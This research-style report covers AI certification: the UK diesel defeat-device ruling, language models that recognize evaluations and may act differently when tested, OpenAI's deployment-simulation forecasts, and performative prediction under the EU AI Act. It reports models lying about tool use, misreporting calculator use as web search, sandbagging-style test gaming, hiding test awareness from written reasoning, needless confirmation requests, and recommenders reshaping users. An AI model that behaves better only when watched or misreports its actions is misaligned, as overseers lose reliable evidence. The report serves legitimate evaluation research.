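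Courts in the EU have generally read the same words more broadly. For example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a device that operates for most of the year cannot qualify for the engine-protection exception, while Cockerill held that it can. She declined to follow the EU court's post-Brexit decisions because they appeared to contain errors and she had far more evidence before her, according to *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx emissions litigation* (2026) from Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers whose members represented some of the carmakers. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the claimants' lawyers called her interpretation "significantly narrower" than that elsewhere in Europe.

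Cockerill refused permission to appeal on 8 October, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026), but the claimants can apply directly to the Court of Appeal. They intend to do so, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026).

### What a gap can prove

Some of the court's doubts were about measurement. Results from identical laboratory tests of one car can each vary by about 10%, so a comparison of two single tests can be off by as much as 20%. The sample cars were also old, and engineers had to restore their original software before testing them. These problems are good reasons to distrust a small difference, but they cannot explain why a C200 emitted 6.5 times the limit.

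A switch would produce a gap that large, but so would a thermal window or a catalyst that works badly at motorway speeds. If all three were common in cars of that generation, a large gap would not help much in telling which one a particular car had.

Bernard and colleagues try to separate the explanations by changing one condition at a time. If emissions are low in the official test, rise when conditions change and stay high after the original conditions return, suspicion is strong, because the conditions no longer explain the difference. If emissions are high even in the official test, the car is probably faulty. On a closed track, the team drove the C200 around the same lap 14 times. From the tenth lap, the car used less AdBlue, although the driving had not changed and the engine was producing about as much NOx as before.

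The lower dose looks like a software decision to save AdBlue, but it could also be correct. According to Cockerill, the catalyst stores ammonia from the AdBlue, and when it is full, further dosing releases ammonia into the air without cleaning the exhaust any better. Deciding between these explanations would take measurements of tailpipe emissions and, ideally, the software itself.

The strongest evidence in both the Volkswagen and London cases came from inside the car. Experts in London examined the original software and its settings, and the claimants pointed to the manufacturers' internal documents. A road test can justify opening an investigation and show that people are breathing more NOx than the certificate implied, which is a problem whether or not a court finds a defeat device. To establish deliberate test recognition, investigators generally need more than a gap between laboratory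 and road emissions.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers also know some tests in advance, and they can lawfully tune a model to do well on them without making it equally good elsewhere. Measurements in ordinary use might reveal the difference, as road tests did for cars. If a language model behaves worse with customers than in its evaluation, the cause can be hard to identify, as with cars. It could be distribution shift, tuning to the test, or evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

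The comparison between Volkswagen's cars and language models is weakest on intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that switched settings during tests, so investigators could look for the two sets of settings, the condition that selected between them, and people who knew about it. A language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the provider intending or knowing it. Investigators would then have no line of code or incriminating memo to find, and the model's parameters are not labeled as an engine map's are.

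Cockerill's definition would be hard to apply to such a model, because it requires a purpose of making the product work better in the test. The EU's newer Euro 7 rules offer a more promising template. They ban any "manipulation device", which includes a design element that results in a vehicle breaking the rules in ordinary driving while appearing to comply in tests. This part of the definition depends on the result, and the regulation's recitals call for a broad interpretation in line with the EU court's decisions, although Cockerill saw the word "manipulation" as support for her reading of the older law. A similar rule for AI could cover a switch that emerged in training as well as one that somebody wrote.

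AI behavior is harder to measure than NOx, which has a unit and a legal limit and can be measured on any car with the same instrument. Nothing comparable measures whether a hiring system ranks applicants for the right reasons. But data from real use can be easier to collect for AI. The provider of a hosted model can often record how people use it, which would allow random audits of live traffic, while the West Virginia researchers had to install equipment in each car and drive it around California.

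The cues that revealed a test were also comparatively easy to remove for cars. Volkswagen's software relied on a handful of inputs, and after a few minutes of ordinary driving these no longer matched the laboratory test. A language model could respond to almost any feature of a prompt or its setting, so evaluators may not know what to change to make a test look like real use.

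## AI models that can tell a test from real use

Many tests of language models contain signs that they are tests, such as exam questions, suspiciously convenient tools or a statement that someone will grade the answer. Evaluation awareness is the ability to notice such signs, whether or not the model mentions them. Any model that reads documents well will probably have some of it. This ability does no harm by itself, but it becomes a problem if the model also behaves differently when it notices the signs.

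### Recognizing a test and acting on it

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, distinguish the capability to recognize a test from the propensity to consider the question unprompted and act on the answer. A short calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *a* of test cases and a share *b* of real ones. It misbehaves at rate *s* when it suspects a test and at rate *u* when it does not, and the cases are otherwise alike. Its tested rate is then *a* · *s* + (1 − *a*) · *u*, its deployed rate is *b* · *s* + (1 − *b*) · *u*, and

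deployed − tested = (*a* − *b*) · (*u* − *s*).

The gap between test results and real use disappears if the model is equally likely to classify a case as a test in both settings, or if that classification doesn't affect its behavior. Suppose instead that it classifies 99% of test cases and 5% of real cases as tests, and misbehaves only in the remaining cases, 2% of the time. Its misbehavior rate will be 0.02% in testing and 1.9% in real use. This is the identity behind deVadoss's transfer bound, with the model's classification as the context.

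Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse in a test than in real use, because it judges that actions in a simulation have no consequences. An assessor who knows only that a model recognized the test therefore can't tell whether it behaved better or worse than it would in real use.

### How well models recognize tests

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell a test from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which ones came from tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score 0.5. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95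 on transcripts of agents at work. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

Li and colleagues, at the research program LASR Labs and the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with newer models and tests. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models each answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

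The models sometimes differed on which details indicate a test. One transcript included a request for a profit calculation in Excel and a statement that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 classified the request as ordinary business use.

Small differences between models deserve little weight because the measurement is biased. A set of questions chosen for one model understated the ability of others by up to 0.08. Which model wrote a real transcript also explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, since every judge rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because a direct question gives it the best chance. The limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which they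 say nobody has tested.

Evaluators can make some tests very hard to recognize. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues simulated an AI research assistant working inside an AI company. A second model played the user and made up the output of the assistant's tools. They also ran everyday programming tasks from the institute's own work through this simulation. When shown a simulated transcript and a real one, most of the models they tried picked out the simulation less than half the time, and the best did so 62% of the time.

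The same models could still recognize scenarios that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. In their written reasoning, they often cited the high stakes and sensitivity of the situation. Souly and colleagues therefore separate suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, which better simulation can reduce, from suspicion caused by the task itself. If the same task made a model equally suspicious in real use, *a* would equal *b* and the test would still be valid. But companies probably do not yet give models many of these high-stakes tasks, so there is little real use to compare with the test. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models, but call this only initial evidence, partly because of evaluation awareness.

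### Silence in a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers count how often this reasoning mentions a test. In the sabotage scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned in 12.7% of cases that it might be being tested with reasoning switched off, and in 17.1% with it on. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. Opus 4.5 raised the possibility less often, but it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling some of the tests from real use when Souly and colleagues asked directly.

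The gap between the two measures was much wider for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite the institute's results in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An assessor who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen, even though the model had become better at recognizing tests.

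Researchers have also looked for awareness in the numerical activity inside a model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested six open models with probes, which are simple detectors that read this activity. In every model, the best probe separated test prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the probe's score and stated awareness stayed below 0.19. A probe may respond only to the style of benchmark questions, so these results don't prove that the models were silently aware.

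To check such methods, Donnelly and colleagues needed to know when a model had recognized a test without saying so. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity, using ten probes and two other families of methods. None predicted it reliably, even though this model relied on fairly obvious cues to recognize tests. Assessors therefore have no reliable way to check whether a model that doesn't mention a test has recognized it.

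Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

The size of *u* − *s*, the effect of suspicion on behavior, seems to vary with the model and the behavior. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, telling the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites an experiment in which removing test-aware reasoning increased covert actions by models. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are in a test,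 it has little effect on what they do.

These findings can all be true, because a model may behave differently when an evaluator announces a test, yet behave much the same whether or not its reasoning mentions one. But an assessor can't assume that a new model behaves the same when it suspects a test, and measuring the difference requires knowing how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. This avoided a misleading pass but left the model without that assessment.

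### Forecasting misbehavior from real conversations

An assessor who doesn't know *u* − *s* can still shrink the gap by bringing *a* close to *b*, so that test cases arouse no more suspicion than real ones. OpenAI tried to do this by building its tests out of real conversations, a method Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

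Researchers start with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, from which software has removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after a user message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehavior. Another model then grades the replies for each known kind, and the share it flags is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in that way after release. The researchers later apply the same graders to real conversations with the released model and compare the rates with the forecasts.

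The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from harassment to false claims of having finished a task. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
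| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating "facts" its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulating conversations made the tests hard to recognize. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Typical signs of a test were exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it classified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork. For simulated conversations, the share classified as tests and two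 measures based on the model's written reasoning were all within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a test made of adversarial prompts, which were real conversations selected because earlier models had misbehaved in them. This test can be compared with the simulation on nine kinds of prohibited content across three changes of model. In 13 of these cases, the rate of prohibited content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the adversarial prompts did so in seven (54%).

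That comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the adversarial test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it recorded no failures for any model and so could not predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the adversarial test in seven. But the real rate of extremist content changed in all three, which shows that a test every model passes perfectly can miss real changes in behavior.

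Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, and stay so from one model to the next, so any method that can tell common kinds from rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

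The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat this assumption of no change, but the results did not support it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average error score was no better (*p* = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The simulation is still useful to a certifier because it can predict increases in misbehavior, which an assumption of no change cannot. For example, it predicted that a new model would lie about its tools three times as often as the old one.

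The GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table were also not made strictly before release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved their method after the launch and registered a second set on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The first set was not significantly better than either alternative. The final analysis shows an advantage over the adversarial prompts (*p* = 0.047), but the team had corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes and does not call this result confirmatory.

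### Calculator hacking

The largest miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. This first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during the period. They later found the behavior by running their audit on a simulation of the GPT-5.1 release, so the audit would have warned them before launch.

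For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation had predicted a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled.

To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations. Because the users' messages came from the right period, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service. These differences explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the differences came from the software they used to generate the replies, which they have since changed.

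The 2.5-fold figure weakens the earlier objection that conversations with an old model are an imperfect guide to those with a new one, since the resulting error was modest for these two models. But an assessor who sees only the forecast can't know whether the simulation has another fault like the one that caused the 21-fold miss.

### What a certifier could do with a forecast

A benchmark score rarely measures how often users will meet a problem. A deployment simulation estimates a rate per reply, which an authority could compare with a limit and later with the rate in real use. OpenAI has begun to publish such figures. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies would be flagged as potential harassment before any other safeguards acted, but warned that its estimates sometimes have significant biases (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). Under the AI Act, a provider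 could commit to such a forecast in its technical documentation and report the actual rate through its post-market monitoring.

A correct forecast would still leave some doubts. The same graders produce both the predicted and observed rates, so both omit any misbehavior the graders overlook. Graders for deception often rely on the model's written reasoning, which Astra's results suggest may become less reliable. Rates also drift while a model is in use. For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during that time.

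A notified body or other outside assessor would need access to the provider's conversations or a substitute for them. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to decide a close case.

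Even with private data, the method gives little information about rare harms, whose rates are hard to bound in any test. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The old conversations may also not include anything similar to a new use. If a company gives a model access to patients' records for the first time, no earlier user will have asked it to change one. A provider launching its first product has no earlier conversations to use.

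The ChatGPT data also excluded business accounts and the interface other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. High-risk uses under the AI Act, such as sorting job applications, are likely to occur in this excluded traffic. The provider of a product that sorts job applications could run its own simulation on past applications, but OpenAI's accuracy figures would not apply to that simulation.

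Long agentic tasks are even harder, because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 programming tasks by its own employees. When the imitating model had access to the original code, records of earlier tool calls and read-only network services, a model trying to pick out the real transcript did no better than chance. OpenAI has since used this approach on more than 54,000 internal tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor.

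These comparisons covered what an agent does next from a point an earlier run had already reached. Over a long task, an agent creates much of its own situation, since each file it changes affects what it finds later. The more a new model's choices differ from the old model's, the less the recorded tool responses can help the simulator, but the certifier most needs to know about those differences.

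## Performative prediction and systems that change the conditions they were tested in

An agent that edits files changes its own situation, but a system that only makes predictions can do so too if people act on them. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank did not set its rates that way in the past, its records do not contain this effect. The deployment distribution, the mix of cases the model meets in use, therefore does not exist until the bank starts using the model, so a tester cannot sample it in advance, as they could in principle with ordinary distribution shift.

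*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its standard mathematical form. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

### The distribution map

The framework replaces the single fixed distribution of ordinary statistics with a distribution map, *D*(*θ*). Here *θ* stands for a model's parameters, and *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of cases that results from deploying that model. If *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) is the model's loss on a case *z*, such as its squared error, the performative risk is the average loss on the cases that the model itself brings about:

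PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

A test before sale measures the average loss on some earlier distribution instead.

A model *θ*PS is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that *θ*PS produces:

*θ*PS minimizes E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*PS).

Retraining a stable model on its own data therefore returns the same model. A model *θ*PO is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all:

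*θ*PO minimizes E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

The search for an optimal model compares candidates by their error on the data each would produce, so it favors models that make the world easier to predict. In a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2*f*, where *f* is the forecast probability of heads. The stable forecast is 0.75, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time, and its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.83 is wrong, since the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because the higher forecast makes the coin less random. This forecast is optimal but not stable, and retraining would move the model away from it.

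Stability is also much easier to certify than optimality, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. An assessor can deploy a model, collect the resulting data and check whether retraining changes anything. To certify optimality, the assessor would have to know how every other possible model would have changed the world.

### A model that passes, fails and recovers

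Suppose a bank tests a model that predicts the default rate at each of its branches. In past data, the rates average 10% across branches, with a variance of 1. The model predicts 10% for every branch, so its mean squared error is 1, and it passes.

The bank then uses the predictions to set interest rates, and each predicted percentage point adds half a point to the actual default rate, so the average becomes 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. The squared error is the variance plus the square of the average miss, or 1 + 5² = 26. The model has not changed since it passed, and the test correctly measured its error on the old loans.

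The bank can retrain the model on the new data, but the new predictions change the default rate again. The table shows four versions of the model, first with this response factor of 0.5 and then with a factor of 1.2:

| Version | Prediction (factor 0.5) | Actual average | Squared error | Prediction (factor 1.2) | Actual average | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 26 | 10 | 22 | 145 |
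| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 22 | 36.4 | 208 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 2.6 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 300 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 1.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 | 431 |

With a factor of 0.5, each retraining halves the prediction's distance from 20. A prediction of 20 leads to an average of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so a model that predicts 20 is stable. In this example, that model is also optimal, because the predictions move the average without changing the variance.

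At that point the squared error is back to 1, and the model would again pass an accuracy test. But its predictions have doubled the number of borrowers who default, which the test would not detect.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. The three quantities have fairly intuitive meanings:

- **Sensitivity, *ε*,** limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. It measures the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, counting both how much probability has to move and how far.
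- **Strong convexity, *γ*,** is the minimum curvature of the loss. When it is high, the loss rises steeply as the parameters leave their best values, so the data hold the retrained model firmly in place.
- **Smoothness, *β*,** limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. When it is low, a small movement in the data cannot pull the best model very far.

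For squared error, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so retraining converges if the sensitivity is below 1. In the bank's case the sensitivity is the response factor, so the condition holds at 0.5 but not at 1.2. At 1.2, the default rate must eventually stop rising because it cannot exceed 100%, but by the fourth version about three quarters of the loans default. At a factor of exactly 1, the prediction rises by 10 points with each retraining and no stable value exists.

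A provider may be able to measure the response factor from its own updates. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two retrainings are enough if the response is linear and nothing else changes in the meantime. The bank's predictions rose by 5 points and then by 2.5, so the factor is 0.5, and the bank can calculate the stable value of 20 without retraining again.

Hardt also proves that penalizing large predictions can make retraining converge when the response factor is above 1, but this does not make the predictions accurate. With a factor of 1.2 and a penalty of half the squared prediction, the bank's model would settle at a prediction of 33.3 while the actual default rate was 50. The model might still rank the branches correctly, because in Hardt's setup the penalized predictions stay proportional to the part of the outcome that they do not affect.

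### Stability without restrictions on the response

The convergence condition assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, which is often untrue when people act on a threshold. Suppose a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%, and every student who gets help graduates and no one else does. No single prediction is then stable. If the model predicts failure, the students get help and graduate. After retraining, the model predicts success, so nobody gets help and nobody graduates.

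Even when a stable model exists, it can be very hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one becomes PPAD-complete once *εβ*/*γ* is slightly above 1. It is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both obstacles by choosing at random among several models. The models come from a "no-regret" learning algorithm, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If the provider keeps every model the algorithm produces and picks one at random for each prediction, the mixture is approximately stable, and it gets closer to stable the longer the algorithm runs. The proof requires no assumption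 about how people respond.

The school example shows that this guarantee may mean little in practice. The school could use one model that predicts slightly under 50% for everyone and another that predicts slightly over 50%, each for half the students. Half the students would then graduate, and no single prediction would do noticeably better than 50% on the combined data. The mixture is stable, but its forecasts are no more informative than a coin toss, and half the students go without help that would have worked.

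This method can also require a very large number of deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) later reduced the number to roughly *d* · log(1/tolerance), where *d* is the number of parameters and the tolerance is the permitted departure from stability. It also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when the tolerance is small. If *εβ*/*γ* is at most 1, where *ε* is the sensitivity, averaging the parameters of the models in the paper's mixture gives one stable model.

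For a credit scorecard with 20 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about a hundred deployments, ignoring constants. That is a great improvement in theory, but every deployment affects real borrowers, and conformity assessment is supposed to be complete before the first one. For a neural network with millions of parameters, the formula gives too many deployments to be practical.

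### A measured case in city traffic

Navigation apps predict travel times, drivers choose routes based on those predictions, and their choices change the travel times. Google measured part of this loop in ten large American cities, as Arora and Kreidieh (2026) report in *The power of collaboration*. The company selected about 100 congested road segments in each city. For six months it alternated between days with normal routing and days on which Google Maps favored other routes with similar travel times.

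The change altered the recommendations for under 2% of observed trips, but on the selected segments speeds rose by about 2% and fuel consumption per unit of distance fell by 0.5 to 1%. Across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at peak hours.

These effects are small and beneficial, but they reached drivers who did not use the app, which is why it mattered that Google switched whole cities. If Google had changed randomly selected trips, drivers on the other trips would also have benefited from the faster roads, and comparing the two groups would have understated the effect.

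### Systems that gain by shifting their own inputs

In the examples so far, the models changed the world only as a side effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a system learns to change its own inputs because this improves its score. Its main example is a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can score higher by predicting better or by changing its audience so that people's clicks are easier to predict. The exaggerated coin forecast is a very small-scale example of the second method.

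In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous move. Defecting raised its immediate reward by half a point but lowered its reward on the next move by a full point. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should always have defected. A developer might want this shortsightedness because an agent that ignores the future has nothing to gain from altering its surroundings.

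Agents trained in the ordinary way defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. Learners that happened to cooperate had created better conditions for themselves by the time the algorithm compared scores, so it copied them. Q-learning, another standard method, sometimes failed even without this selection, and in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

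The researchers also simulated a news service in which showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users gradually left if they disliked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. Typically, only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps.

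As a remedy, the team moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next. This reduced the unwanted behavior to near normal levels in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

For certification, this is a harder version of the problem with proxy goals. Moving the coin in CoinRun was enough to tell two goals apart, but rearranging past clicks cannot show whether a system is predicting its users or making them predictable, because past users cannot react to it. A test would need people, or a good simulation of people, who respond to the system. How the system was trained also matters, because the same score can reward different behavior under a different training method.

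The researchers made it possible for the recommender to shift users in their simulation, so these results do not show that commercial recommenders do this. A change in a real audience would not prove that a system had learned to cause it, because the simulated audience also changed under ordinary training, though more slowly.

### What Article 15 covers

Article 15 of the AI Act addresses feedback loops, but only for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Providers must design these systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must mitigate any such loops.

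The bank's first model would fall outside this rule because it learned nothing after launch, yet its squared error rose from 1 to 26. Article 10 goes somewhat further and covers fixed models too. It requires providers to examine their data for possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. But data collected before launch contains no response to the new model. Neither article specifies how to measure a feedback loop or how strong one is allowed to be.

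The focus on bias is defensible, since feedback is sometimes the purpose of a system. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning that makes drivers brake, so that the predicted crash does not happen. A rule against all feedback would prohibit the warning because it prevents crashes. Judging the system by its accuracy in use would penalize it for the same reason, since every successful warning would count as a false alarm.

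### Testing on real people before sale

Article 60 comes closer to solving the problem because it allows providers to test Annex III systems in real conditions before sale, under a plan approved by the national authority. A test may last six months and may be extended by six more. Participants must generally give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Such a test lets the provider observe at least part of *D*(*θ*) before signing the declaration of conformity, but Article 60 does not require one.

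The provider could use the test to check whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and comparing what happens to the two groups. If the outcome occurs with probability *a* after one prediction and *b* after the other, the minimum number of people per group at the usual 5% significance level is about

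*N* = 3.84 · [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²].

Detecting a rise in defaults from 10% to 15% requires at least about 336 people in each group, and detecting a rise from 10% to 11% requires about 7,200. With groups of these sizes, the test would still miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires roughly twice as many people. The calculation also assumes that predictions affect everyone similarly. If a high predicted risk makes some borrowers more careful and pushes others into default, the groups' average default rates could be equal and the test would find no effect.

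This method would be difficult to apply to credit under Article 60. The bank would have to treat randomly chosen borrowers as risky, and those who agreed to this might differ from its other customers. It could cancel a high interest rate afterwards but could not undo a default the rate had caused. Many defaults would also occur after the longest permitted test ended.

### Why a small pilot can miss effects of scale

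Suppose the response in the bank example depends on how much of the market uses the model, because borrowers who face a high rate at one bank can still go to another. If the effect is proportional to market share, a pilot with 2% of the market moves the average default rate from 10 to 10.1 and the squared error from 1 to 1.01. A large pilot could detect this change, but the change would look harmless. At full adoption, the same model would move the average to 15 and the error to 26.

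A system's effects can also reverse as more people use it. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome while raising the share of drivers who follow an app from 0 to 100%. In heavy traffic, a few drivers following the app generally reduced emissions, partly by spreading cars over more roads. When most drivers followed it, they crowded onto the same roads. In Rome, Bing Maps reduced emissions most at 20% adoption, but past a threshold it increased them by up to 9.1% compared with no app. In Milan, Google Maps still reduced emissions at full adoption. A pilot with a fifth of drivers would have given good results in both cities and would not have revealed that emissions would rise in Rome as adoption grew.

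*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what a pilot can guarantee about the whole population. In the worst case, the people in the pilot behave as the model predicts while everyone else does the opposite, so the pilot produces misleadingly good results. The paper proves limits on the resulting error that depend on the size of the pilot and become weaker as a larger share of participants change their behavior. These limits assume that the population responds continuously to changes in the model, so they don't cover sudden jumps at a threshold.

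The better design is to test a whole city or regional market, as Google did. For a system that sorts job applications, most employers in a region would have to use it long enough for applicants to learn what it favors and rewrite their applications. Article 60 would then require informed consent from the applicants, and those who refused would still compete for jobs against people who had adapted to the software.

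## Provider updates to hosted language models

In the bank example, the model stayed the same while borrowers' responses to it changed. When a company builds its product on a hosted language model, the model can change too. The product sends each request to a model that another company, such as OpenAI or Google, runs on its own servers. That provider can change the system that produces the answers even if the customer's code, including the model name in it, stays the same.

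### What sits behind a model name

Suppose a firm sells software that asks a hosted model to score job applications. The score depends on several components, and a change to any of them could alter it without a new name:

| Component | What it does | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Further training makes the model stricter about gaps in employment |
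| Serving precision | How finely the servers store each weight | Coarser rounding saves money but reverses some close decisions |
| System prompt | Instructions that precede each request | A new instruction to be brief removes the reasons for a score |
| Filters | Block certain requests or answers | A stricter filter rejects applications that mention a conviction |
| Routing | Sends each request to a model and server | Long applications go to a smaller, cheaper model |
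| Retrieval | Finds documents for the model to read | A new search index returns an outdated job description |
| Tools | Programs the model can use | Web access lets the model look up applicants |

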